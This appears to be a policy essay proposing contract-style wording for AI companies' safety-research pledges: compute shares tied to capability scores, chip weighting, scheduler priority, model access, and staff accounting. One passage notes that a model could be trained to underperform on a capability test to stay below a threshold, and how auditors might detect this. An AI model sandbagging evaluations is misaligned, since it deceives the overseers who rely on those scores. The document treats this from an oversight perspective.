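A deadline set by date can come far too late if models improve faster than expected. ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, proposes tying safety's share of compute to model capabilities, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Companies would give safety 25% of compute by the time models reach 205 points, and more after that. GPT-6 Astra scores 169.

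The 25% and the score of 205 both come from rough analogies. Safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of a nuclear plant's capital costs, and ptd takes the midpoint. For the score, ptd compares the $700 billion of damage from the Chernobyl disaster with the $3 billion to $6 billion from a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and assumes that danger doubles every five points. The gap is seven or eight doublings, which puts the score close to 205. The post describes the doubling assumption as heavily simplified and inaccurate, and construction costs at nuclear plants are weak evidence of how many chips safety researchers need. The 25% would also take effect late, because the forecast that ptd uses puts AI that outperforms top experts at 210, only five points higher.

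The AI Futures Project would use different evidence to decide when to raise its proposed minimum. It would start the minimum low enough that little harm follows even if companies effectively spend all of it on capability research, and raise it once the arrangement seems to produce safety progress without much capability progress. This guards against wasted compute, but someone has to judge the research before the share can rise.

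A capability trigger is a useful addition to a minimum that applies from the first day. It has to cover unreleased models, or a company could keep its best one in-house and stay below the threshold. A company could also train a model to do badly on the test. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks and seeing whether its score jumps. A single threshold also gives a company a reason to stop just short of it, which a sliding scale avoids. For example, a minimum of 5% at 165 points that rises by half a percentage point for each further point reaches 7% at 169 and 25% at 205.

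### Recommended wording

The clauses below cover the base and the period. The numbers are examples, and a company starting from a low share might prefer the sliding scale to the single step in the last clause.

1. In every calendar quarter from January 1, 2027 to December 31, 2030, the Company will give safety research at least 20% of the base for that quarter.
2. The base is all the weighted chip-hours available to the Company and its affiliates during the quarter, for any use, on chips they own, lease or rent, including idle chips. It leaves out chips they rent to others for those others' own work.
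3. The base also includes chip-hours that another firm uses to train or run the Company's models, or to produce training data for them. Work stays in the base if the Company moves it to a partner or an affiliate, or changes what it calls the work.
4. The head of the safety team, and nobody else, may postpone up to two percentage points of a quarter's share. The Company adds them to the next quarter's share, and nobody may postpone them again. This does not apply in the final quarter.
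5. Chip-hours above the minimum count toward the next four quarters, hour for hour, but cannot bring any quarter's share below 15%.
6. The minimum rises to 25% in the quarter after any of the Company's models, released or not, scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index as calculated on the date of this pledge, and no later than January 1, 2029.

If the lab in the example signed this at the start of 2027 and no model reached 205 before 2029, it would owe 20% of its compute for two years and 25% for the next two. That comes to 980 units, compared with 20 under the loosest reading of its original promise.

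## Specifying the hardware

The clauses on the base use weighted chip-hours but don't set the weights. They also let a company fill the safety team's share with chips no other team wants, as reportedly happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team.

Any large AI company has older chips. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the new B300 already brought in most of NVIDIA's AI revenue, while the older H100's share had fallen below 10%. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) notes that demand for chips still exceeds supply. Companies therefore have good reason to keep old chips running alongside new ones.

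### One fleet, five shares

Four properties of a chip matter most to an AI researcher. Arithmetic speed is the number of calculations the chip can do per second. Memory limits the size of the model the chip can hold. Memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can read from that memory, and link speed is how fast it can exchange data with neighbouring chips. All four tend to improve with each generation, but by different factors.

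Suppose a company runs 2,000 NVIDIA A100s (announced in 2020), 4,000 H100s (2022) and 4,000 B200s (2024), and gives its safety team all the A100s.

| | A100 | H100 | B200 | Safety team's share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 20% |
| Memory per chip (gigabytes) | 80 | 80 | 180 | 13.3% |
| Link speed per chip (gigabytes a second) | 600 | 900 | 1,800 | 10% |
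| Memory bandwidth per chip (gigabytes a second) | 2,039 | 3,350 | 8,000 | 8.2% |
| Arithmetic per chip (trillion operations a second) | 312 | 989 | 2,250 | 4.6% |

The company can truthfully announce that safety research has 20% of its chips. The team's share of the arithmetic is

(2,000 × 312) / (2,000 × 312 + 4,000 × 989 + 4,000 × 2,250) = 624,000 / 13,580,000 ≈ 4.6%.

The most relevant share depends on the work. Training a model mostly uses arithmetic. When a model writes an answer, the chip must read the model's parameters from memory again for each new word or piece of a word, so memory bandwidth often limits the speed. For a team that spends its time querying trained models, the effective share is therefore closer to 8.2% than to 4.6%, but still far below 20%.

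The arithmetic figures are for dense 16-bit calculations. Each number takes up 16 bits, and a chip works faster on shorter, less exact numbers. "Dense" means that the chip processes every number, including zeros. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion operations a second for the H100, which is twice the dense figure, but the chip reaches that speed only when the zeros fall in a pattern it can skip. A company that used the A100's figure with skipping, 624 trillion, and the dense figures for the other chips would raise the team's apparent share from 4.6% to 8.8%.

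A chip's name doesn't determine its properties either. NVIDIA also made an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, which would reduce the team's share of the memory from 13.3% to 7.1%. One version of the H100 has about three quarters of the arithmetic speed in the table and 60% of the bandwidth.

### Experiments that old chips can't run

Some work doesn't fit on old hardware. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing VC, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that needs about 1,053 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits. A server typically links eight chips directly to one another. Eight H100s hold 640 gigabytes, as do eight of the larger A100s. Eight B200s hold 1,440 gigabytes, according to NVIDIA.

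A researcher with only the older servers can work around this in two ways, but both have drawbacks for safety work. Storing the model's weights in fewer bits makes the model smaller but changes it slightly, so an experiment on whether it deceives its users would not test exactly the model those users get. Splitting the model across several servers leaves it unchanged but slows it down, because the network between servers is much slower than the links inside one. Experiments that record the model's internal activity at every step add still more traffic.

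Older chips may also not support the number format a model uses. The A100, for example, has no 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so a team would have to convert a model built for that format.

No conversion ratio handles these cases well. If an A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100, enough A100s will count as equal to any cluster, even for an experiment that can't run on A100s.

### Choosing a unit

A company can state the amount of compute in at least five ways. Counting chips is the simplest and the easiest to abuse, as the fleet above illustrates. It also isn't clear what counts as one chip. A B200 consists of two large pieces of silicon in one package, and a GB200 combines two such packages with a conventional processor, so a single GB200 could count as one, two or four chips.

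Weighted chip-hours solve the worst of this problem. Larsen and Dean propose that a company log the chip type and hours for every job so that the hours can be weighted, and they describe the weighted hours as "quality-adjusted". Their sample log includes chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon.

The result depends heavily on which quality a company adjusts for. Larsen and Dean's list of things to publish includes the conversion ratios but omits the hours for each type of chip, and a reader needs both to redo the calculation. Few developers volunteer such details. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026 and found that hardware choices varied widely and were seldom disclosed.

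A company can game the weights by choosing a property on which its old chips compare well with its new ones. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory, as IFP points out, so the two have the same weight if the weights are based only on arithmetic speed. But Wing VC reports that the H200 runs one large model up to 1.9 times as fast. A company could give its safety team the H100s, keep the H200s and report an equal split. The weights also depend on how many bits each number has. By NVIDIA's preliminary figures, its next generation, Rubin, does about 4 times as much dense arithmetic as an H100 at 16 bits and almost 9 times as much at 8 bits.

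The gap between arithmetic and practical speed is large across the industry. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. If a company grew at those rates and kept its safety team at 20% of the arithmetic by giving it more of last year's chips, the team's share of the capacity to run agents would fall to about 11%. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, offers an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. This index would be a better weight for a team that mostly runs models.

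A pledge stated in total operations doesn't need a reference chip. At data-sheet speed, 10<sup>24</sup> operations take about 890,000 A100-hours or 123,000 B200-hours. But real jobs run well below data-sheet speed, so a company that counts every allotted chip at full speed might deliver less than half of what it reports. Operations on different chip designs also aren't equivalent. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that comparing them can mean "comparing different units of work". This affects the companies most likely to make pledges. Anthropic runs its models on over a million of Amazon's Trainium chips, and OpenAI uses chips from Cerebras, as Peake notes in *AI Chip Architectures*.

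Market rental value reflects every property that customers pay for, including memory. *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* (Downing, 2026) reported a rent of $13,200 a month for the four chips, or about $4.50 per chip-hour. At that price, a pledge of $10 million in compute comes to 2.2 million chip-hours. A company that rents chips by the thousand probably pays much less. If its own cost were $2.50 per chip-hour, $10 million would buy 4 million, so it could save almost half of the pledged amount by valuing its chips at a small customer's price. Shortages also raise the rent of old chips, even though the chips are no faster.

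Measured speed on named workloads comes closest to what researchers care about. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* regularly publishes speed measurements for many chips, along with cloud prices, so a pledge could rely on an outside source. But a company can choose workloads that suit its old chips or tune its software for the test. Results also go out of date because software keeps improving, as Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) emphasise in *InferenceMAX*.

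### Mirroring the fleet

Even with perfect weights, a company could meet its pledge without giving the team any of its newest chips. In the example, it could reach 20% of the arithmetic with all 2,000 A100s, 2,115 H100s and no B200s. The team would have 41% of the chips but couldn't run an experiment that needs a B200.

The better rule is to give the team 20% of each type: 400 A100s, 800 H100s and 800 B200s. It then has 20% of the arithmetic throughput, memory, bandwidth and rental value, so nobody has to agree on a unit. Weights are still necessary when the team exchanges one type for another or carries hours into another quarter, but a company gains much less by skewing them.

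This rule could scatter the team's compute across many small groups of chips, none of them large enough for a serious experiment. The pledge can fix that by counting chip-hours over the quarter. Eight hundred B200s for 13 weeks provide about as many chip-hours as all 4,000 for 18 days, and a team that wants to run one very large experiment may prefer the 18 days.

The company could also define chip types too broadly. If "Hopper chips" is one type, the team may get H100s but no H200s. The pledge should therefore list chips as separate types whenever their model, memory or interconnect differs.

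### What to borrow from procurement

Buyers of expensive equipment have long had to stop suppliers from delivering something that fits the wording of the order but doesn't do the job. Their simplest tool is a list of minimum characteristics. For a safety team, a minimum such as "1,100 gigabytes of memory across directly linked chips" would cover the Llama example, but would soon be too low for newer models. It is safer to require enough linked memory to run the company's largest model in the number format the company itself uses.

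A buyer can also name a product and accept an equal. US federal purchasing rules require a buyer who writes "brand name or equal" to describe the important characteristics an equal product must have. A pledge of "H100s or equal" that doesn't list these characteristics would leave the company to decide what is equal. The list should cover software compatibility, because a team whose code runs on NVIDIA's chips may need months to adapt it to Google's or Amazon's.

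The US Department of Energy goes further and specifies how fast its supercomputers must run real scientific programs. In 2014, its Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore laboratories asked for bids on new machines in a joint purchase called CORAL. They wanted a peak speed of at least 100,000 trillion operations a second (at 64 bits, so not comparable with the figures above), 4 petabytes of memory and at most 20 megawatts of power. They also set targets for the new machines to run programs that use most of a machine at once 4 times as fast as their existing machines did, and a mix of smaller jobs side by side 6 times as fast.

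Oak Ridge's existing machine, Titan, had a peak of about 27,000 trillion operations a second, so the required peak was only 3.7 times as high. A bidder could have met it with chips that had a high peak speed but couldn't get data fast enough to reach it in practice. The program targets made this much harder to do. They also let bidders propose different designs, and the laboratories chose two. Oak Ridge and Livermore bought machines from IBM that started work in 2018. Argonne chose a design from Intel, but Intel later dropped the chip it was based on, and Argonne got a different machine years late. This is another reason to leave chips on order out of the base.

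Before a laboratory accepts a supercomputer, it runs acceptance tests to check that the machine meets the contract. A safety team can do the same with a few of its own jobs, such as sending 10,000 prompts to the newest model, retraining a mid-sized one and recording the internal activity of the largest. It can then compare the speed of these jobs with the speed capability researchers get on the same number of chips of the same type. This catches problems that data sheets don't cover, such as slow networks, faulty servers and outdated software.

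Each job has to pass separately. If one runs at twice the required speed, another at exactly the required speed and a third doesn't run at all, the average still meets the requirement. The team should also repeat the tests every quarter, or the company could fix up the cluster just long enough to pass once.

IT contracts often also include a refresh clause, which obliges the supplier to replace equipment as newer models come out. If the company in the example gives the team its 20% of each type of chip, freezes that list and then buys 4,000 Rubins, the team's share of the company's arithmetic capacity falls to 9.2%. This can happen quickly. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Mirroring the fleet every quarter works as a refresh clause, provided the company can't exempt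 new chips by calling them a pilot.

### When old chips are enough

A lot of good safety research doesn't need the newest hardware. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits, which fits easily on one A100. Retraining all of it in the usual way takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes, so two 80-gigabyte A100s are often enough. A researcher might repeat that training 500 times to see how much the results vary. Those runs don't have to communicate, so slow links between them do no harm. The 2,000 A100s in the example could do 1,000 such runs at once.

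For this kind of work, a team may be better off with more old chips than with its exact fifth of the new ones. Based on the chips' arithmetic speeds, 100 hours on a B200 equal about 721 hours on an A100. The 721 hours also allow 1.8 times as much memory traffic, so the exchange helps jobs limited by memory bandwidth. The company benefits too, because it gets back the chips that its other teams want most.

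A manager could pressure the safety team to "choose" the old cluster. To reduce this risk, only the head of the safety team should be able to request an exchange, and the team should be able to reverse it the next quarter. If the company badly wants the new chips, it can offer more than the standard ratio.

### Recommended wording

These clauses assume the quarterly share and the base defined earlier. The numbers are again examples.

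1. The share that the Company owes safety research in a quarter applies separately to each type of chip in the base. Two chips are of different types if they differ in maker, model, memory or link speed.
2. A new type counts from 30 days after the Company first uses it for anything other than testing the hardware.
3. The head of the safety team may take the quarter's hours on any type as more chips for fewer days.
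4. The head of the safety team, and nobody else, may exchange hours on one type for hours on another, at the weights in clause 5 or better. The team may end an exchange at the end of any quarter.
5. The weight of a chip is its dense 16-bit arithmetic speed divided by 989 trillion operations a second. Speeds come from Epoch AI's public database of machine learning hardware or, for chips missing from it, from the maker's data sheet.
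6. At least one group of directly linked chips in the team's share must be able to run the Company's largest model, released or not, in the number format that the Company uses.
7. Each quarter, the safety team may test its chips on up to five jobs of its choice. Every job must reach at least 90% of the speed that it reaches on the same number of chips of the same type in use for capability research. Chips that fail do not count toward the share until they pass.
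8. The Company publishes the chip-hours for each type every quarter, both in total and for safety research, together with the weights and any exchanges.

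## Specifying priority, queue time and access

A safety team can be promised a fifth of every type of chip and still spend much of the week waiting for its jobs to run. On a shared cluster, scheduling software controls when a job starts, how many chips it gets and whether another job can stop it. Managers set the rules for that software, so a pledge has to cover the rules as well as the chips.

### How a cluster decides who runs

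*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta uses Slurm, a widely used open-source scheduler, on two clusters. Each project has a quota, which limits how many chips it can use at once. Once a job has run for two hours, a higher-priority job can take its chips, and no job can run for more than seven days.

A quota like this is only a ceiling. It keeps a safety team from using more than, say, 800 chips, but doesn't ensure that the team ever gets 800. A reservation does, because it sets chips aside for one team for a fixed period.

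Slurm ranks waiting jobs by a score. *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, part of the documentation from Slurm's developer, SchedMD, describes the score as a weighted sum of nine factors. They include the job's size, its time in the queue, its priority class and its team's fair-share score, which is high if the team has recently used less than its assigned share of the cluster.

The weights matter a great deal. In an example set-up for AI clusters, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives fair-share a weight of 5,000 and priority class 2,500. Suppose a safety job has a fair-share score of 0.9 and a class score of 0.1, while a product job has 0.4 and 1. If they are equal in everything else, the safety job goes first:

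0.9 × 5,000 + 0.1 × 2,500 = 4,750, against 0.4 × 5,000 + 1 × 2,500 = 4,500.

If an administrator swaps the two weights, the safety job gets 2,750 and the product job 6,000. The team's assigned share of the cluster hasn't changed, but its jobs now wait behind the product group's.

Fair-share also does little to make up for old shortfalls. By default, Slurm halves the weight of past use every seven days, so use from four weeks ago counts for only a sixteenth as much. A team that got almost nothing in January gets hardly any extra priority for it in March. Slurm also evaluates jobs that can preempt others, jobs with reservations and jobs in higher-ranked groups of servers before it compares fair-share scores.

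Much safety research consists of small jobs that test models, and these don't necessarily start sooner than large ones. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found that evaluation jobs waited longest even though they were the shortest and needed the fewest chips. Most of the chips were reserved for training new models, and the evaluation jobs shared the rest at low priority.

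Public research centres charge projects more for higher priority. NERSC's *QOSes and Charges* lists the rates at a US government computing centre, which deducts the charges from each project's budget of server-hours.

| Class | Charge per hour on a GPU server | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | 2, or 4 once the project has spent 20% of its budget this way | High priority |
| Regular | 1, or 0.5 for jobs on at least 128 servers | Medium priority, up to 48 hours |
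| Preemptible | 1 for the first two hours, then 0.25 | Other jobs can stop it after two hours |
| Overrun | 0 | Very low priority, only for projects with no budget left |

NERSC charges a 48-hour preemptible job 2 + 46 × 0.25 = 13.5 hours of budget per server, or 28% of the regular rate. NCAR, a US centre for atmospheric research, charges 20%. These rates show that a company shouldn't add preemptible hours to ordinary ones as if they were worth the same. They don't measure how much work a preemptible job loses, though, because NERSC sets its discount partly to encourage people to use the class.

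### What preemption costs

Slurm can cancel a preempted job, return it to the queue or suspend it until the chips are free again. SchedMD's *Preemption* gives the default warning time as zero. Under the University of Chicago's *Job Scheduling & Priority Policy*, a job gets five minutes to save its work and later restarts from the beginning of its script.

Suppose a low-priority job runs for six hours at a time before another job preempts it. It loses 1.5 hours of unsaved work on average and takes half an hour to restart. Its useful time, the share of allotted chip time that produces work the team keeps, is

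(6 − 1.5 − 0.5) / 6 = 4 / 6 ≈ 67%.

If the job also waits three hours for chips after each preemption, it does four hours of useful work in every nine, or 44%. Kokolis and colleagues, who count waiting in the same way, estimate that large jobs with the highest priority at Meta reach about 90%.

Part of the loss is in the researchers' hands. An average loss of 1.5 hours means that they save their work every three hours. A standard rule, which Kokolis and colleagues use for hardware failures, puts the best interval at roughly

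√(2 × time to save × average time between interruptions).

If saving takes five minutes, the interval between saves should be √(2 × 5 × 360) = 60 minutes. Saving every hour would raise useful time from about 65% to 77%, after accounting for the time spent saving. A company can fairly ask its safety team to do this, but the team would still lose a lot of work to preemption.

Preemption can be far more frequent at busy times. *GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that the eviction rate of preemptible tasks on an Alibaba cluster of 10,365 chips averaged about 49.5% over four weeks. The rate ranged from 2.3% at quiet times to 93.5% in the late morning, when researchers most want to run something and look at the result.

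### Enough hours, too few chips at once

The safety team in the earlier example has 800 B200s, or about 1.75 million chip-hours a quarter. Suppose the cluster limits each job to 256 chips and 48 hours. The team wants to run an experiment on 640 chips for five days. This would take 76,800 chip-hours, only 4.4% of its quarterly amount, but the job can never start, even though the company can still report that it delivered every chip-hour. If the researchers can redesign the experiment for 256 chips, it will take at least 12.5 days and seven jobs.

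Even without such a limit, large jobs tend to wait longer because enough chips have to be free at once. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) reports that on a Princeton University cluster with 319 chips, the median wait was nearly two hours for jobs on one chip and two days for jobs on several. About 95% of jobs asked for a single chip, and the researchers suggest that the long waits may discourage people from asking for more. A company could therefore cite a lack of large requests as proof that its safety team doesn't need large jobs, even if the team stopped asking because of the waits.

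A scheduler can gather chips for a large job by holding each one as it becomes free, which leaves some of them idle. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) simulated holding more than 1,200 servers for a job due four hours later, and the share of servers in use fell from 90% to below 50%. A company can therefore reasonably ask for notice of very large jobs.

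### Access that chip-hours don't measure

Besides chips, the team needs access to a model. If it can only send prompts, it can test how the model behaves. It needs the weights, which are the numbers the model learns in training, to record the model's internal activity or retrain it. To find out where an unwanted behavior came from, it may also need the training data and copies of the model saved during training.

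Timing matters as much as the kind of access. Suppose a company starts using a new model internally on March 1 and releases it to the public on June 1. A safety team that gets the model after 60 days has 32 days to study it before the release, while a team that gets it after three days has 89. The company's own staff and AI agents may have been relying on the model since March. The pledge's deadline for giving the safety team access should therefore be counted from the first day that anyone outside the group that trained the model can use it.

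Companies have good reason to restrict access to weights, because a thief who copies them has the model. But capability researchers work with the same weights every day, and a safety team can work in the same secure environment, under the same rules, without adding much risk. Amodei has promised outside evaluators employee-level access, and a company's own safety researchers should have at least as much.

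Engineering support is easy to overlook. A new model often comes with new software, and a safety team may lose weeks getting its tools to work with that software if the engineers who wrote it have no time to help. The pledge can name an engineer for the team to call on, or promise it the same response times that capability researchers get.

Finally, the team needs the right to run its experiments without a product team's approval. OpenAI's managers reportedly held back its Superalignment team by refusing it chips. A manager who has to approve each experiment can do the same less visibly, for example by asking for another review of any study that might delay a launch. Security staff may need to check an unusual experiment, but they should have a deadline and apply the same rules to capability research.

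### How a service-level agreement works

Cloud customers have similar problems, and they deal with them through service-level agreements. A service-level agreement sets a measured standard of delivery and a consequence for missing it. Google Cloud's *Compute Engine Service Level Agreement (SLA)* has the usual five parts:

- The indicator is what the provider measures, here the share of minutes in which a rented machine is up.
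- The target for most single machines is 99.9%.
- The measurement window is a calendar month, so a machine can be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days.
- The exclusions are failures that don't count, such as those outside Google's reasonable control.
- The credits are a discount on future bills, starting at 10% of the month's charge for the machine.

The value of such a promise depends on its definitions. Google Cloud counts a machine as down only if the machine loses its external connection or access to its disk, and it excludes errors caused by quotas. A company that used these terms for its safety team could refuse the team chips for a month by setting a low quota and still report perfect service.

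NVIDIA's agreement for DGX Cloud, which rents out servers full of AI chips, deals more directly with capacity. In the November 2025 version, NVIDIA's monthly target is to deliver 95% of the server-hours it committed to.

If a customer rents 100 servers for 30 days, or 72,000 server-hours, NVIDIA can fall short by 3,600 server-hours and still meet the target. All 100 servers could be unavailable for a day and a half, or five could be unavailable all month. In the second case, an experiment that needs all 100 servers can't run that month.

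NVIDIA also leaves out gaps shorter than 60 minutes. If every server dropped out for 50 minutes in each six-hour period, the measured capacity would be 100%. But a job on those servers would also lose unsaved work and have to restart each time. With the losses from the earlier example, its useful time would be

(360 − 50 − 90 − 30) / 360 ≈ 53%.

The exclusions also cover all maintenance, "whether planned or unplanned", and cyberattacks. A capacity shortfall counts only if it has an impact that the customer reports, and the customer has two months to file a detailed claim. The only remedy is a credit for the interruption, rounded up to the nearest day, and the customer can use it only toward a future DGX Cloud order.

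These terms may suit a business that can move its work elsewhere, but they would be poor for a safety team, which can't switch to another provider and may need its results before a particular model comes out.

Averages over individual servers hide a similar problem. DigitalOcean promises 99.5% uptime for its GPU machines and measures it for each server separately. If 100 servers each met that target exactly and failed independently, all 100 would be up together only 61% of the time (0.995<sup>100</sup>).

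AI companies know how to get better terms when they are the customer. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which Altman signed in May 2025, bars the cloud company from changing the technical specifications without OpenAI's written consent and from substituting hardware that performs worse. CoreWeave must also give at least five business days' notice of routine planned maintenance. OpenAI's 2023 pledge to safety research included no such terms.

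### Targets for a safety team

A company can adapt the same five parts for its own researchers. These targets are examples for the team with 800 B200s.

| Indicator | Monthly target | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 30 minutes | Delays to everyday work |
| 95th-percentile wait (the wait that 95% of jobs don't exceed) | 8 hours | A few important jobs waiting for days |
| Largest job that can start within a day | 800 chips | A quota in pieces too small to use |
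| Preemptions per thousand chip-hours | 5 | Low priority |
| Time from a model's internal release to full access | 3 days, for every model | Research on outdated models |

The 95th percentile wait captures long delays that the median can miss. If 18 of a team's 20 jobs start within ten minutes and the other two wait five days, the median is under ten minutes but the 95th percentile is five days. Alibab (2026), in *OAK*, notes that schedulers built to maximise output can keep postponing jobs that have already waited a long time. Alibab's scheduler gives such jobs extra priority, and when no hardware failed, it came within 4% of the best comparable scheduler. The test simulated only 12 chips, but it suggests that a company can protect long-waiting jobs with little loss of performance.

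The company's wait figures should include jobs that are still waiting and jobs that researchers withdrew after a long wait, as well as jobs that have started. Some jobs may never start. *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (Kunkerkar, 2026) proves that a queue can contain jobs with no finite limit on their wait. Waiting time should count only while the team is using less than its share. Otherwise the team could make the company miss its target by submitting a thousand jobs at once.

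The company should also count one preemption for each chip that stops, because counting one per job understates the losses on large jobs. If other work preempts a job every six hours, counting per job gives 167 preemptions per thousand chip-hours for a single-chip job but only 0.28 for a 600-chip job, although both lose the same share of their work. Counting per chip gives 167 for both. If each preemption loses two hours of a chip's work, the team loses a third of its chip time at that rate, and 1% at the target of 5 per thousand chip-hours.

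The company should test the third target even when no researcher has asked for a large job, because nobody outside the safety team would notice if the team gave up on large jobs. Once a month, the team can submit a short test job for all 800 chips and record when it starts.

Since the safety team doesn't pay a bill, its credit has to be in chip-hours. These should be on the same type of chip and at a time the team chooses, because extra hours on a holiday weekend after the model's release are of little use.

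### Lending idle chips

Guaranteed capacity can sit idle when the safety team doesn't need it, which would be very wasteful at current prices, but shared clusters also waste a lot. The chips in the Princeton study did only 29% of the computing they could have done, even while people waited for days, partly because jobs held chips they hardly used.

Short waits do require some slack. In Kunkerkar's model, waits grow roughly in proportion to

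1 / (1 − *u*),

where *u* is the share of capacity in use. Raising that share from 80% to 95% makes waits about four times as long. A company that wants its cluster full and its safety team served quickly needs a way to fill the team's idle chips with work that can get out of the way.

Under a lend-and-recall rule, other teams can use the safety team's idle chips, but only for jobs that the safety team can preempt. Suppose the safety team uses its 800 chips for 18 hours a day. If the chips sit idle for the other six hours, 25% of the capacity is wasted. If other teams borrow them for those six hours and lose two to unsaved work and restarts, the waste falls to about 8%. With a 15-minute warning, borrowers can save their work and lose only the half-hour restart, which is about 2%.

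Alibaba has shown that lending can work on a large scale. The scheduler Duan and colleagues built for its clusters predicts how many chips high-priority users will need, lends out the rest and tries to preempt the jobs that will lose the least. It reduced evictions by 33% and waits for preemptible tasks by 44%, and on a cluster of more than 10,000 chips it brought in about $460,000 a month. The simulation of the 1,200-server job suggests that lending could also work for very large experiments, because short jobs can run on the servers the scheduler is holding.

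Borrowers may never give the chips back. If a product group uses them to serve customers, a manager will be reluctant to let the safety team cut those customers off. The pledge should therefore ban using borrowed chips to serve customers, and it should make the recall automatic. Slurm can already recall chips automatically if an administrator puts them in two overlapping partitions and gives the safety team's partition higher priority. Slurm then preempts the borrowers' jobs whenever the safety team submits a job that needs the chips.

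The company also has to decide whether lent hours count toward the pledge. If none count, it can miss its target just because the safety team had a quiet week. If all count, it has an incentive to keep the team too small to use its chips. Counting lent hours up to a quarter of the share is a workable compromise.

### Recommended wording

These clauses add to the ones on the base and the hardware. The numbers are examples.

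1. Safety research has a guaranteed reservation for its share of each type of chip. No other team's job may preempt a job that runs within this share.
2. The head of the safety team may accept preemptible hours instead. Each of them counts as a quarter of an hour.
3. The Company meets the five targets in the attached table every month. Waits run from submission to start and include jobs that have not started and jobs that researchers withdrew after more than a day.
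4. Only two things excuse a miss: a failure that stops a whole data centre, and maintenance that the Company announced at least five business days ahead. Together they may excuse no more than 2% of a month's hours.
5. For each target that the Company misses, it owes safety research an extra 5% of that month's chip-hours, on the same types of chip. The head of the safety team chooses when to use them within the next two quarters.
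6. For jobs larger than its reserved number of chips, the safety team gives 14 days' notice. The Company then provides the chips on the agreed date, and the hours come out of the team's quarterly share.
7. Within three days of a model's internal release, the safety team gets its weights, its training data, the copies saved during training and the engineering support that capability researchers get. A release is internal once anyone outside the group that trained the model can use it.
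8. Nobody outside the safety team approves its experiments. Security staff may review them under the rules that apply to capability research and must decide within two working days.
9. The Company may lend idle chips from the safety team's share for preemptible work other than serving customers. It returns them within 15 minutes of a request from the safety team's scheduler. Lent hours count toward the share up to a quarter of it.
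10. Every month, the Company publishes its result for each target, the hours it excused, the hours it lent and its slowest recall.

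## Specifying staff and money

A safety team with plenty of chips still needs people to design experiments and money for expenses such as grants to outside researchers. A company can pad its staff count and budget more easily than its chip-hours. For example, it can give a content moderator the title of safety specialist, or double a reported budget by changing an internal price.

### How 100 posts become 30

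Suppose a company pledges to create 100 new positions in safety research by the end of the year and announces in December that it has created all 100.

| Posts | What the company did | New full-time equivalents of research |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Renamed content moderators and policy staff | 0 |
| 20 | Advertised vacancies that nobody has filled | 0 |
| 20 | Hired researchers who spend half their time on a product team | 10 |
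| 20 | Hired full-time safety researchers | 20 |
| 100 | | 30 |

The moderators and policy staff may do valuable work, but they were already doing it before the pledge.

A company may have vacancies despite recruiting in good faith, because few people are qualified for this research and a search can take months. But every empty post saves a salary, so the company gains from recruiting slowly. The pledge can remove that gain by requiring the company to give the unspent salary to outside researchers once a post has been empty for six months.

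The date of the count matters too. If the 20 full-time researchers joined at an even rate through the year, they had done only ten person-years of work by December. A company could also borrow people from other teams for the week of the count. Averaging the headcount over every pay period in the quarter addresses both problems.

Full-time equivalents don't measure experience. Suppose a team has four senior researchers paid $1 million a year each and six juniors paid $400,000 each. If the company moves the four seniors to capability research and hires four more juniors, the team still has ten full-time equivalents, but its payroll falls from $6.4 million to $4 million. Readers can see the change if the company publishes payroll and pay grades next to the headcount.

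### Pay records that reflect the work

Universities have a similar problem when they charge a professor's salary to a research grant, because professors also teach and often work on several grants at once. The US federal regulation *§ 200.430 Compensation—personal services* (eCFR) requires salary charges to be based on records that accurately reflect the work people did.

The records have to cover everything the employer pays a person for, and the total can't exceed 100%. This catches overbooking that isn't obvious from any one team's figure, such as when the safety team books 60% of an engineer's time, a capability team 60% and a product team 30%, for a total of 150%.

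A budget drawn up before the work doesn't count as evidence by itself. An employer can use one for interim bookkeeping, but must later compare it with what people did and correct the final charge. Changes in how staff divide their time that last only a month or two don't matter if the division is reasonable over a longer period.

The rules also cover cost sharing, in which a university promises to pay part of a project itself. The university must document the salaries it covers just as it documents those it charges to the government. Cost sharing is the closest parallel to an AI company's pledge, where the company pays all the salaries and the public still needs to know what the staff worked on.

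Auditors check time-and-effort records. ProcurementExpress' *2 CFR 200 § 200.430* reproduces a 2025 audit finding against a recipient of two Department of Education grants. The auditors classed the problem with its records as a significant deficiency.

The grant rules don't require timesheets, which AI researchers would probably hate and which people tend to fill in by guessing when they're weeks late. COGR's *Guide to 2 CFR 200.430* (2015), written for research universities, explains that formal effort reports and certifications are allowed but no longer required if the institution has strong internal controls.

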